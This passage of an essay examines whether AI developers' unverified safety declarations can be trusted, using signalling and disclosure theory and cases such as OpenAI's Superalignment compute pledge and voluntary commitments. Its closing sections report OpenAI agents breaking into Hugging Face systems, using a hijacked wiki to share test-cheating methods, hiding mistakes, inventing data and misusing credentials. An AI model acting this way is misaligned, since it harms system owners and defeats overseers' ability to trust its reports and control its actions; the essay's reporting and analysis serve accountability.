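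Mistral, a French developer that releases its models' weights for download, told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the Index's method penalises open developers, because their customers decide how to adapt a model and can add their own safety controls. This objection has some force for indicators that assume the developer controls how people use its model, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework. Axios also points out that several of the experts have strong concerns about advanced AI, which may have affected their view of companies that play down the danger.

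eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model will perform in use. A company can have excellent whistleblowing rules and a model that gives dangerous advice. The Index includes tests of models as well, but it averages them with everything else.

Other people who rate developers have had similar complaints. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked the maker of another scorecard why it had so many numbers if he wasn't happy with them. Stein-Perlman (2025) replied in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. That is a reasonable defence of publishing rough scores, though readers tend to forget how rough they are. According to Axios, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, says the Index already affects discussions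 inside companies. If he is right, companies have a reason to improve their grades, whether by real changes or by easier means.

### How a published indicator invites relabelling

Once people reward a number, companies have a reason to change the number rather than the thing it measures. Besides relabelling other work as safety research, a company can raise its safety share by shrinking the research total. Suppose developer B, in the first year of the example above, reclassifies 150 of its 400 units of research as product engineering. Its 12 units of safety work are now measured against 250 units, so their share rises from 3 to 4.8 per cent. Few readers would notice, because they would be watching how the company defines safety rather than how it defines research.

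EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, made this kind of criticism of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose. It argued that the index gave too much weight to things companies can easily "address on paper without making real change" and was biased against openly released models, a complaint similar to Mistral's.

Test scores have a related weakness. *What is a benchmark?*, an online explainer, summarises work by Ren and colleagues (2024), who found that many safety benchmarks closely follow a model's general ability. A developer can therefore report better safety scores just by making its model more capable, which critics call safetywashing. Rising benchmark scores in a declaration would not prove that the developer had done safety research.

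Some items are harder to relabel than others. Renaming a team doesn't change the fact that someone has left the company. The number of hours people spend reviewing AI-written changes is harder to inflate than the number of changes reviewed, because a reviewer can approve a hundred in a minute. Using several indicators also helps, since a company that moves 60 people into its safety teams on paper would have to explain why the teams' compute and output hadn't changed.

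### When knowing more about rivals raises the danger

Rivals would read the declarations too, and game theorists have studied how they might react. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

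A team receives 1 if it wins and there is no disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but regards a rival's safe victory as being as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by a gap *d*. It wants as much safety as it can afford while staying just in front, so its safety level *s* is higher than the follower's by exactly *d*. The follower has a choice. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*) × *s*. If it cuts its own safety very slightly, it wins and can expect about *s* − *d*. It will keep cutting until the two are equal:

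*s* − *d* = (1 − *e*) × *s*, so *s* = *d* ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

In this model, with full enmity, a leader that is 0.9 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.9, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of disaster. A leader that is only 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. More teams and more enmity also increase the risk, especially when cutting corners counts for more than skill.

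Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman compared three situations: teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; each knows only its own; or everyone knows everyone's. Their surprising conclusion was that information tends to increase the danger. Solving the model for two teams gives these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Capabilities from 0 to 2, full enmity (*e* = 1) | Capabilities from 0 to 1, half enmity (*e* = 0.5) |
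|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Their own only | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 42% |

In both columns ignorance is safest, since a team that doesn't know where it stands has little reason to gamble. But real developers know roughly how capable their own models are. Disclosure would move them from the second row to the third, and the effect differs between the columns. In the first, the danger rises from 33 to 42 per cent, because teams that discover they are close cut safety to almost nothing. In the second, it falls from 56 to 42. With less enmity, a team that can see it has a comfortable lead can maintain full safety, whereas a team that can't see its lead keeps cutting corners in case a rival is close behind.

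*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), a later paper by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, models races in which better performance improves a team's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee victory. In the model, races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a big difference to the chance of winning. Revealing capabilities reduces the danger if it shows that one side is far ahead, because neither side then gains much by cutting corners. It increases the danger if it shows that the sides are close. Whether disclosure is harmful therefore depends on what it reveals and on how much a small lead improves the chance of winning.

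This isn't encouraging for frontier AI, where the leading companies are often only months apart. A small lead may also matter a lot if the leader can use its AI to speed up its own research. But the race models are simplified. They assume that there is one race with one winner, that teams can't learn safety methods from one another, and that no government can punish recklessness. They also assume that information is exact and arrives all at once. A declared headcount would give a rival only a vague hint about capability, and often one it already had, since developers hire each other's staff and test each other's models. Publishing something that rivals know but the public doesn't is unlikely to intensify the race, and it still helps the public.

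### Which declarations reveal capability, and which reveal caution

The race models are about capability, and of the four groups of items, funding and compute would reveal the most about it. Total research compute is a large part of what makes a company capable, while the safety share mostly reveals caution. But publishing both would also reveal how much compute is used for everything else. If 3 per cent of 400 units goes to safety, for example, 388 units are left. A company could publish only the share, but then the public couldn't tell whether safety teams had enough compute.

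Personnel figures are less revealing. Rivals can already estimate the number of researchers, while the number of safety staff and departures from their teams mainly show how cautious a developer is. Publication policy mainly shows this too, but a change in what a company publishes can expose a discovery. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. A developer that announced a new ban on papers about one training method would show its rivals which method to investigate.

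A company's research scope can reveal information about both risk and competition. If a company declares that it is trying to automate its own research, rivals learn about its direction and perhaps its progress. A declaration that it has ruled out a dangerous technique is evidence of caution, but rivals also learn that they could gain an advantage by using the technique.

Rivals might respond to evidence of caution by copying it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers want to look "best in class", and so may improve their practices when a competitor shows better ones. Rivals might also relax their own precautions. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.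 OpenAI's safety framework also allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour.

Under rules like these, a rival's declaration can directly affect a developer's precautions. If one company declared that it had stopped testing models before using them internally, a competitor could cite the declaration to justify doing the same, but no company could use its rivals as an excuse to stop if they all declared that they still ran the tests. Declarations could also affect a joint pause. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing down, but only if other well-resourced developers in several countries stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify.

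## Why would anyone believe a statement that nobody checks?

Developers mostly give readers no way to check their declarations, so readers have to ask whether a developer with something to hide would have published the same thing. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, mostly with job applicants and sellers in mind. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most theories of direct communication into those where people can withhold facts but can't lie about them, and those where people can say anything without penalty. A developer falls between the two because it can lie but may be found out.

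### When talk is free

Cheap talk is a message that the speaker can send without effort or penalty and the audience can't check. It can still be informative if the speaker and the audience want similar things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender whose message influences a receiver's decision, which affects both of them.

Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its next model is, on a scale from 0 to 100, while the public thinks every level equally likely. The public wants precautions that match the danger. The developer wants precautions 10 points weaker, so if the danger is 50, it prefers precautions of 40. If the public believed exact figures, the developer would report 40. If the public learned to add 10, the developer would report 30, and each further correction would lead to a lower report, so the public couldn't rely on exact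 figures.

People can believe a rough statement that nobody checks. Suppose the developer says only "low" or "high" about its model, on a scale of 0 to 100, and the public takes "low" to mean anything below 70. The public responds with the middle of each range, 35 for "low" and 85 for "high". A developer whose model is exactly at 70 would like precautions of 60, which is 25 points from either response, so it doesn't mind which word it uses. Below 70 it prefers the response to "low" and above 70 the response to "high", so it has no reason to lie.

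Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, the sender of an informative message always divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range contains the true one. The closer the two sides' interests, the finer the ranges can be. In the example, a gap of 2 points instead of 10 would allow up to five levels. With a gap of 25 or more, the developer would always choose whichever word produced weaker precautions, so the public should ignore both words. Whatever the gap, another possible outcome is that nobody listens and the sender therefore has no reason to say anything meaningful.

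In the example, "low" covers 70 points of the scale and "high" only 30, so a reassuring message is much less informative than a worrying one. This is a reason to give more weight to a developer's admissions than to its reassurances, provided the admissions really go against its interests. A company that wants investors to think its models are powerful may gain from sounding worried about them.

### Signals that a careless developer can't afford

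When a speaker's interests conflict with the audience's, the audience can still learn from the costs the speaker takes on. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers could learn about applicants from their education, even if education didn't make anyone better at the job. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. Each unit of education, counting money, time and effort, costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers a half.

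Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education, and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who got the education would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 available without it, while a more productive worker would end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. Only the more productive workers get the education, so employers are right to believe that educated workers are more productive. Any threshold between 1 and 2 would work.

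Spence's condition is that a signal must cost less for people who have the quality in question. If education cost both groups the same, however much that was, they would all make the same choice and employers would learn nothing. The table applies this test to some things a developer might do, and its entries are inferences.

| Act | Cost to a careful developer | Cost to a careless developer |
|---|---|---|
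| Publishing a long, general safety report | Staff time | The same |
| Spending 10 per cent of research compute on safety | The compute, less the value of findings it wanted anyway | Nearly the full price of the compute |
| Letting former staff criticise it freely | Some unfair criticism | Unfair criticism and well-founded criticism |
| Delaying any release that fails a published test | An occasional delay | Frequent delays, or a public breach |

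A signal in Spence's sense has to be visible, as education is to the employers in his model. Readers can't see how a developer spends its compute. They see only its description of the spending, which takes almost no effort to write, so an unverified compute share is not a signal in this sense, however expensive the actual allocation would be. A contract that lets people speak, or a late release, is stronger evidence because outsiders can see it.

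Spence also noted that the cost of a signal takes the place of reputation, and that reputation matters more for people who are prominent in their market. Job seekers rarely return to the same employer, but developers publish reports several times a year to much the same readers. A developer caught making a false statement would find it harder to persuade those readers the next time, which gives some weight even to statements that are easy to make.

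Signalling can also be wasteful. If the two kinds of worker are equally common and nobody signals, employers pay everyone the average, 1.5. With the signal, the less productive get 1 and the more productive are left with 1.25 after the cost of signalling, so both are worse off. Developers could likewise end up worse off if they all felt obliged to fund showy safety projects that taught them nothing.

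### Why readers should treat silence as bad news

Economists reached a more optimistic conclusion about facts that an audience can check later. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a seller who knows how many apples are in a closed box. Buyers can tell from the size of the box that it holds between 0 and 100. The seller may say nothing or make a claim such as "at least six", but may not lie, since buyers will eventually open the box.

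A seller with seven apples in a box would do better to say "at least seven" than "at least six", because buyers would pay more. Buyers can therefore take "at least six" to mean exactly six, and silence to mean that the box is empty, so any seller with something to show will show it. Economists call this unravelling, because silence stops working for the best sellers first, then for the next best, and so on down. The argument holds even for a monopolist whose customers have never dealt with it before.

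Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal pieces of data but can't misreport them. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that the salesman withholds information only if it is very unfavourable. The salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

A reader could apply this to developers, taking "more than 5 per cent of our research compute" to mean barely more than 5 per cent. The reader would take the "10+" that Z.ai gave the Future of Life Institute as the size of its product safety team to mean ten, and would assume the lowest plausible figure for a developer that gave none.

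Grossman's result depends on claims being easy for others to check. People can check which medical school a doctor attended and how many malpractice suits he faces. If he claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, nobody can test it, because he hasn't explained what "best" means. A developer's statement that "we take safety extremely seriously" can't be tested for the same reason.

If the argument is right, governments need only forbid lying, and disclosure will follow. Grossman distinguished laws against fraud from laws that force sellers to disclose in this way. The American state laws on frontier models forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, though it is doubtful whether a staff or compute figure would count as one. Yet most developers publish neither figure. Taken literally, extreme scepticism would mean that Google DeepMind does almost no safety research, which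 its published papers disprove, so some part of the theory must not fit.

Grossman also suggested warranties for qualities that are too hard to describe or check. A carmaker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and a bad carmaker would have to pay far more often. Similarly, an AI developer could promise to pay a large sum to a research fund each time it had to report a critical safety incident. But a full warranty in Grossman's model leaves the buyer as well off as if the car hadn't broken down, and no payment could do that for the victims of a catastrophe. The promise would also give the developer a reason not to report incidents.

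### Why developers stay silent anyway

Grossman assumed that companies lose nothing by disclosing. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) dropped that assumption because a company's facts may help its competitors. Suppose developers' safety efforts have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, a developer gains as much as readers think its score is, and a developer that discloses loses 20 because rivals learn from the figure. A developer with a score of 40 would gain 40 − 20 = 20 by disclosing. If everyone below 40 stays silent, readers assume a silent developer has that group's average score, which is also 20. So 40 is the cut-off, and readers can't tell a silent developer at 35 from one at 2. If the loss from disclosing were 50 or more, nobody would disclose.

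This probably explains part of what AI developers do. Chan and colleagues rate the division of research compute as highly sensitive, so a developer that devotes a respectable share to safety may still decide that publishing the figure would reveal too much to rivals. Developers have a much weaker excuse for not disclosing departures from safety teams, because rivals would learn little from them.

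Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) relaxed a different assumption, that the audience knows the company has the information. Milgrom had already pointed out that his own result depended heavily on this assumption. His buyer could in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he suggested that later work should drop that assumption. Suppose three developers in ten have never measured their safety effort, and readers can't tell which. With the same scores as before, but free disclosure, the cut-off is about 35. Developers that know they score below this stay silent, and readers can't distinguish them from developers that never measured their effort.

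A company could credibly say it doesn't have a figure for staff time spent on safety, which few employers track, but hardly for total research spending. Readers could make this excuse harder to use by asking developers which figures they collect as well as what the figures are. That wouldn't help if a company had chosen not to measure something in case the answer was bad.

In Milgrom's model, a buyer can take in only a few of a salesman's many pieces of data. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. If a developer with thirty internal measures published its best four, a reader should likewise assume that the other twenty-six were no better than the weakest of the four. People reading a press release are more likely to think that the four are typical.

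Unravelling also requires the audience to agree on what counts as good news. A developer that declared it was using a third of its research compute for safety might please the public but alarm investors, who could conclude that its next model would be late. A company may therefore withhold a figure that would please one audience if it might alarm another.

Even without these obstacles, real people may not be sceptical enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the theory in the laboratory with a simple game between a sender, who holds private information, and a receiver. For example, the sender might get a whole number from 1 to 5, which they can show or hide but not falsify. The receiver then guesses the number and earns more for an accurate guess, while the sender earns more when the guess is high.

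A trusting receiver who sees nothing guesses 3, the average, so senders with 1 or 2 hide their numbers. A receiver who works this out guesses 1.5, so a sender with 2 does better by showing it. Then only senders with 1 have any reason to hide.

Participants who acted as senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and on average those expectations were correct. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of undisclosed information, at least without repeated feedback.

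The public almost never learns a figure that a developer has not disclosed, whereas someone who buys a box of apples finds out by evening how many were in it. Readers therefore don't get the feedback that might have taught them to be suspicious. Professional analysts may do better than laboratory volunteers, but they also get little feedback on these figures.

### How often would a careless developer lie?

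Suppose half of all developers are careful, and always truthfully declare that they are. Each careless developer makes the same claim with probability *q*. Out of 100 developers, 50 careful ones make the claim and so do 50 × *q* careless ones. The chance that a developer making the claim really is careful is therefore

50 ÷ (50 + 50*q*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *q*).

If every careless developer lies, *q* is 1 and the chance that a developer making the claim is careful stays at 50 per cent, so readers have learned nothing. If half of the careless developers lie, the chance rises to 67 per cent, and if one in five lies, to 83 per cent. A claim can be useful even though some of the people who make it are lying. The chance also depends on how many developers are careful to begin with. If only one developer in five were careful, and one careless developer in five lied, it would be 56 per cent.

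The probability *q* depends on what lying brings and what it risks. A careless developer that thinks only of its own advantage will lie if

gain > chance of exposure × penalty.

If a developer gains 10 by lying and faces a penalty of 100 if exposed, lying is worthwhile only when the chance of exposure is below 10 per cent. A larger penalty can make up for a smaller chance of exposure. But if the penalty were only 5, even certain exposure wouldn't deter the developer from lying.

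The gain isn't fixed, however, because a false claim is worth more when people believe it. Suppose a developer gains 20 if readers are certain it is careful, 10 if they think it 50 per cent likely, and so on in proportion. Silence brings nothing, because in this example only careless developers are ever silent. With the penalty still at 100, the model gives these results:

| Chance of exposure | Careless developers that lie | Chance that a developer making the claim is careful | Gain from making the claim |
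|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | All | 50% | 10 |
| 12.5% | 60% | 62.5% | 12.5 |
| 15% | 33% | 75% | 15 |
| 20% or more | None | 100% | 20 |

In the two middle rows, the gain from lying equals the expected penalty. If fewer careless developers lied, readers would trust the claim more, the gain would rise above the expected penalty, and lying would become attractive again. So lying starts to decline when the chance of exposure passes 10 per cent, but stops only at 20 per cent, twice the figure from the simpler calculation.

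The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real chance of exposure. The timing of exposure matters too. A developer that expects to be far ahead of its rivals in two years has little reason to fear a scandal in ten. For years nobody publicly contradicted the Soviet Union's returns under the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Soviet government no longer existed when Russia admitted to the biological weapons programme.

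### Do companies have scruples?

The model assumes that a careless developer lies whenever lying benefits it, as economists long assumed about people in general. But *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 experimental studies in economics, psychology and sociology, and showed that people lie surprisingly little.

In a typical experiment of this kind, each participant rolls a die in private and earns more for reporting a higher number. The experimenter can't tell whether any one person lied but can compare the group's reports with chance. If 600 people roll, about 100 should get a six. If 150 report a six, roughly 50 of the 500 who rolled something else lied to get the top prize, although they all could have done so without risk. Abeler and colleagues compared possible explanations for such results and concluded that people mainly want to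 be honest and to be seen as honest.

If the people who run developers are like this, *q* could be well below 1 even with no chance of exposure. This is somewhat plausible, because several people usually have to approve a company's declarations, and any of them may refuse to sign something false.

But in the die experiments, the same person sees the number, reports it and takes the money. In a company, engineers may keep the records of computing jobs while communications staff write the public statement and shareholders benefit, so everyone involved can feel that someone else is responsible. An engineer who knows that the figure is wrong may never see the final text.

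The result of a die roll is also unambiguous, whereas a company that wants to report ten per cent can often find a denominator that produces it. An employee who would never invent a number may be comfortable choosing a flattering one. A dislike of lying also doesn't stop people from keeping quiet, as the senders in Jin and colleagues' experiments showed.

The findings probably apply to companies' plain factual claims, especially if the person who signs the declaration also knows the facts. They give much less reason to trust a company's definitions, or to assume that it has disclosed everything important. A dishonest company with honest staff would presumably rely on selective true statements more than on false ones.

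### Three conditions for an informative declaration

An unverified declaration is informative if it is specific, if later evidence, perhaps from a former employee or an audit, could contradict it, and if being contradicted would harm the developer. Specific claims matter because they give the developer less room to explain away a mismatch with the evidence. If any of the three conditions is missing, readers should believe the declaration only as far as they think the developer's interests match their own.

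The table applies the conditions to four statements, two of them real. The judgements are inferences.

| Statement | Specific? | Could evidence contradict it? | Would that be costly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman's remark in 2024 that more and more of OpenAI thinks about safety | No | Hardly | No |
| "Ten per cent of our research compute goes to safety" | Partly, since it has no period or definition | Only if the true figure is low under every definition | A little, because the developer can say it counted differently |
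| Anthropic's 6 per cent safety share, with its stated week, denominator and rule for mixed work | Yes | Yes, from records of that week's computing jobs | Probably, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when it published the figure |
| "None of our current training runs produces a model that reasons in a form people can't read" | Yes, if it defines borderline cases | Yes, because a single such run would disprove it | Probably, since safety researchers would take it as deliberate deception |

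The last statement, a flat denial, is much easier to disprove than a percentage. To dispute Anthropic's 6 per cent, a critic would need a whole week's records, but one engineer who had worked on a forbidden run could refute the denial. That makes a flat denial riskier for a careless developer to copy, so a careful developer that wants to be believed has a reason to choose claims that would be easy to prove wrong.

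## Have AI developers been truthful and complete when nobody checked?

Developers have been making public promises and statements about safety since at least 2023, and some can now be compared with what people learned later. Developers can fail their readers in four ways. A false statement is untrue when the developer makes it. A broken promise is a commitment the developer doesn't keep. An omission leaves out something important that the developer knew. A silent revision changes a commitment without telling the people who relied on it. Outsiders can easily spot a late report, but they would probably learn of a false compute figure only if an insider disclosed it. The known cases therefore over-represent the failures that are easy to see.

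### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, announced they were leaving, OpenAI disbanded the team.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team that was promised the compute, who said it never received anything close to that amount. They said the team's quarterly compute budgets fell far short of the pledge, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between reviews. The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling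 for compute". The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then on the board, voted to fire Sam Altman, and another said it had been there from the start. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

One source said nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20 per cent, and gave three possible readings. The table shows each as a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

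| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 per cent in total, spread evenly | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 20 per cent in total, mostly at the end | 1–2% | 1–2% | 1–2% | 14–17% |

Tech Brew reports that a magazine investigation from April 2026 put the team's actual share of compute at around 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. That is far below what the first two interpretations of the pledge require, but it matches the first year of the third. OpenAI could have claimed to be on schedule if it hadn't disbanded the team three years before the large allocation of compute was due.

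In July 2024, a group of senators wrote to ask how OpenAI would honour the pledge or, if it wouldn't, what percentage of its computing resources was going to safety research. Senator Schatz's office published the letter. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He also wrote that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company rather than one team. Altman made the same point in a post that NDTV reprinted. Neither gave a figure for what safety work had received so far.

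Kwon's version of the pledge is much easier to keep, because a company-wide total can include safety work that OpenAI would have done anyway. The original wording fixed the amount in July 2023, so if OpenAI's compute later grew tenfold, it could keep the pledge with 2 per cent of the new total. Altman's post left out the words "secured to date". Read literally, he was promising 20 per cent of a growing total, which is far more generous and probably not what he meant.

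OpenAI broke the pledge as its own team had understood it. Outsiders can't judge whether it kept the version Kwon described without a definition of safety work and four years of compute records. His letter also looks like a silent revision, because he presented a looser promise as what the company had meant all along.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from seven companies. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The signatories promised, among other things, to have people attack their models in search of weaknesses, to protect model weights from theft, to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, and to publish what their models could and couldn't do. The White House set up no way of monitoring whether they kept these promises.

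Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording, and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The 16 companies averaged 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. Apple got 4. The weakest items were these:

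| Commitment or indicator | Result |
|---|---|
| Protecting model weights (three indicators) | Average of 17 per cent; 11 companies scored zero |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws (two indicators) | Average of 34.4 per cent; 8 companies scored zero |
| Sharing information with government | 2 of 16 companies |
| Testing for every risk the commitments list | 2 of 16 |
| Empowering trust and safety teams | 2 of 16 |
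| A programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 of 16 |
| Helping citizens understand the technology | None |

Wang and colleagues give the companies' average score for protecting model weights as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. The lower figure fits their other results. Eleven companies scored nothing, three scored two points out of three, and the remaining two must have scored one each. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or about 17 per cent.

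A company could score zero without breaking its promise, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published about themselves, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish. A company might guard its weights very well and prefer not to explain how. So the low scores are mainly evidence that companies left things out, and some of those omissions are reasonable.

The marking was also generous in places. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them didn't make models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

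Vague wording made it hard to judge whether companies had kept their commitments. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, and they attributed many of their disagreements to the language of the commitments. It is hard to show, for example, that a company has broken a promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams." The July version of the commitments also applied only to models more powerful than any on the market when the companies signed.

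Companies kept some of these promises. All 16 described what their models could do, though selling the models required this anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test their models. The eight companies that made sound or image models averaged 83.9 per cent on the labelling commitment, and most had joined a shared industry standard.

It's much harder to show that signing changed what companies did. The July signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September ones 44.6 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices already suited the commitments. They recommend that companies publish a report, six months after making a promise, on what they did because of it.

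### Seoul and Hiroshima

The commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 are easier to judge because they had a deadline. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, stating which risks it would treat as intolerable and how it would respond if a model came close to them. Four more companies joined the original sixteen. Twelve of the twenty published a framework by about the time of the Paris summit, several of them in the final days.

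xAI published only a draft, which it promised to update within three months. The final version arrived in August, about three months late. Two of the original signatories, Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu), still had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute graded them in July 2026. Meeting the deadline didn't guarantee quality either. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management, compared the twelve frameworks with practice in other safety-critical industries and scored them between 8 and 35 per cent.

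The signatories also promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, and reports on individual models are the best test of that promise. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 without a safety report, explaining that the release was experimental. A short report followed about three weeks later, and that August a group of 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety report the following month. Both companies published the information only after the public had begun using the models.

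The G7 governments tried something closer to a declaration. In 2023 they agreed a code of conduct for advanced AI under the Hiroshima process. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, began publishing companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they follow the code. Nobody audits the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The OECD's analysts found that participants used a wide range of methods to identify risks, and that few outside the largest technology companies had tools for labelling AI-generated content.

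The analysts had only the companies' own accounts, so they couldn't tell whether what the companies reported was true. The answers are also mostly general prose, which gives a former employee very little to contradict. A state that files a biodefence return, by contrast, has to give a floor area and a number of staff.

### What developers stopped publishing

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running measure of what AI developers leave out. Stanford researchers and their colleagues give each developer a point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses, such as the wages it pays for data labour.

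| Edition | Developers scored | Average out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 |

The first score comes from Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, and the later two from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The project's website gives the latest average as 41. In 2024 the researchers asked developers to report on themselves, and part of that year's rise in scores came from facts the companies had not published before.

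The 2025 fall in transparency scores overstates how much developers have cut back their disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced some indicators, set a higher standard for others, and scored four companies, among them DeepSeek and xAI, for the first time. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that scores also fell for two companies already in the index, Meta from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Those drops seem too large to be explained by the scoring changes alone. The 2025 paper found companies most secretive about their training data and training compute.

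Stanford HAI concludes that a company's transparency depends mainly on how much the company chooses to care about it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. However, its transparency index gives developers the same point for an inaccurate figure as for an accurate one.

### The incident OpenAI kept to itself

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The disclosure was fairly thorough. OpenAI published a full technical report after an investigation with outside advisers, and two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own findings.

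OpenAI did not disclose that another group of its agents had taken over a largely dormant German wiki that spring and used it to exchange ways of cheating on tests. The public learned of this from Reuters on 4 September. Two outside researchers had found the activity in late August while looking for signs of misbehaving agents, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. Many of the usernames referred to OpenAI, and public server logs also pointed to the company.

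Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. That denial doesn't address the claim about executives, so both accounts could be true. The company acknowledged the incident on 5 September without saying when it had learned of it.

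According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI said it had stayed silent because the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. The second reason is a poor one, because a repeat shows that the earlier case wasn't a one-off. OpenAI also argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, and conceded that its own practices "need to expand", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026).

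The missing standard might explain why OpenAI volunteered nothing, but not why it stayed silent when asked. Pat Ryan, a member of Congress, said that he and his colleague Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that it refused to answer. It isn't clear whether the company already knew about the wiki when their letter arrived.

Regulators may have known more than the public. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but wouldn't say when. Nolan notes that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two days. Depending on the date, OpenAI either met a legal duty without telling the public or filed its report after the press had found out. Nolan quotes Tyler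 Johnston, of the watchdog the Midas Project, as saying that the American transparency laws wouldn't have covered either episode.

### The September framework

OpenAI had promised to publish reporting rules within weeks, and on 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with reports on six incidents. Across these incidents, models had hidden mistakes, invented data, used access credentials without permission, posted files on the internet without asking, and passed messages between tests that were supposed to be separate.

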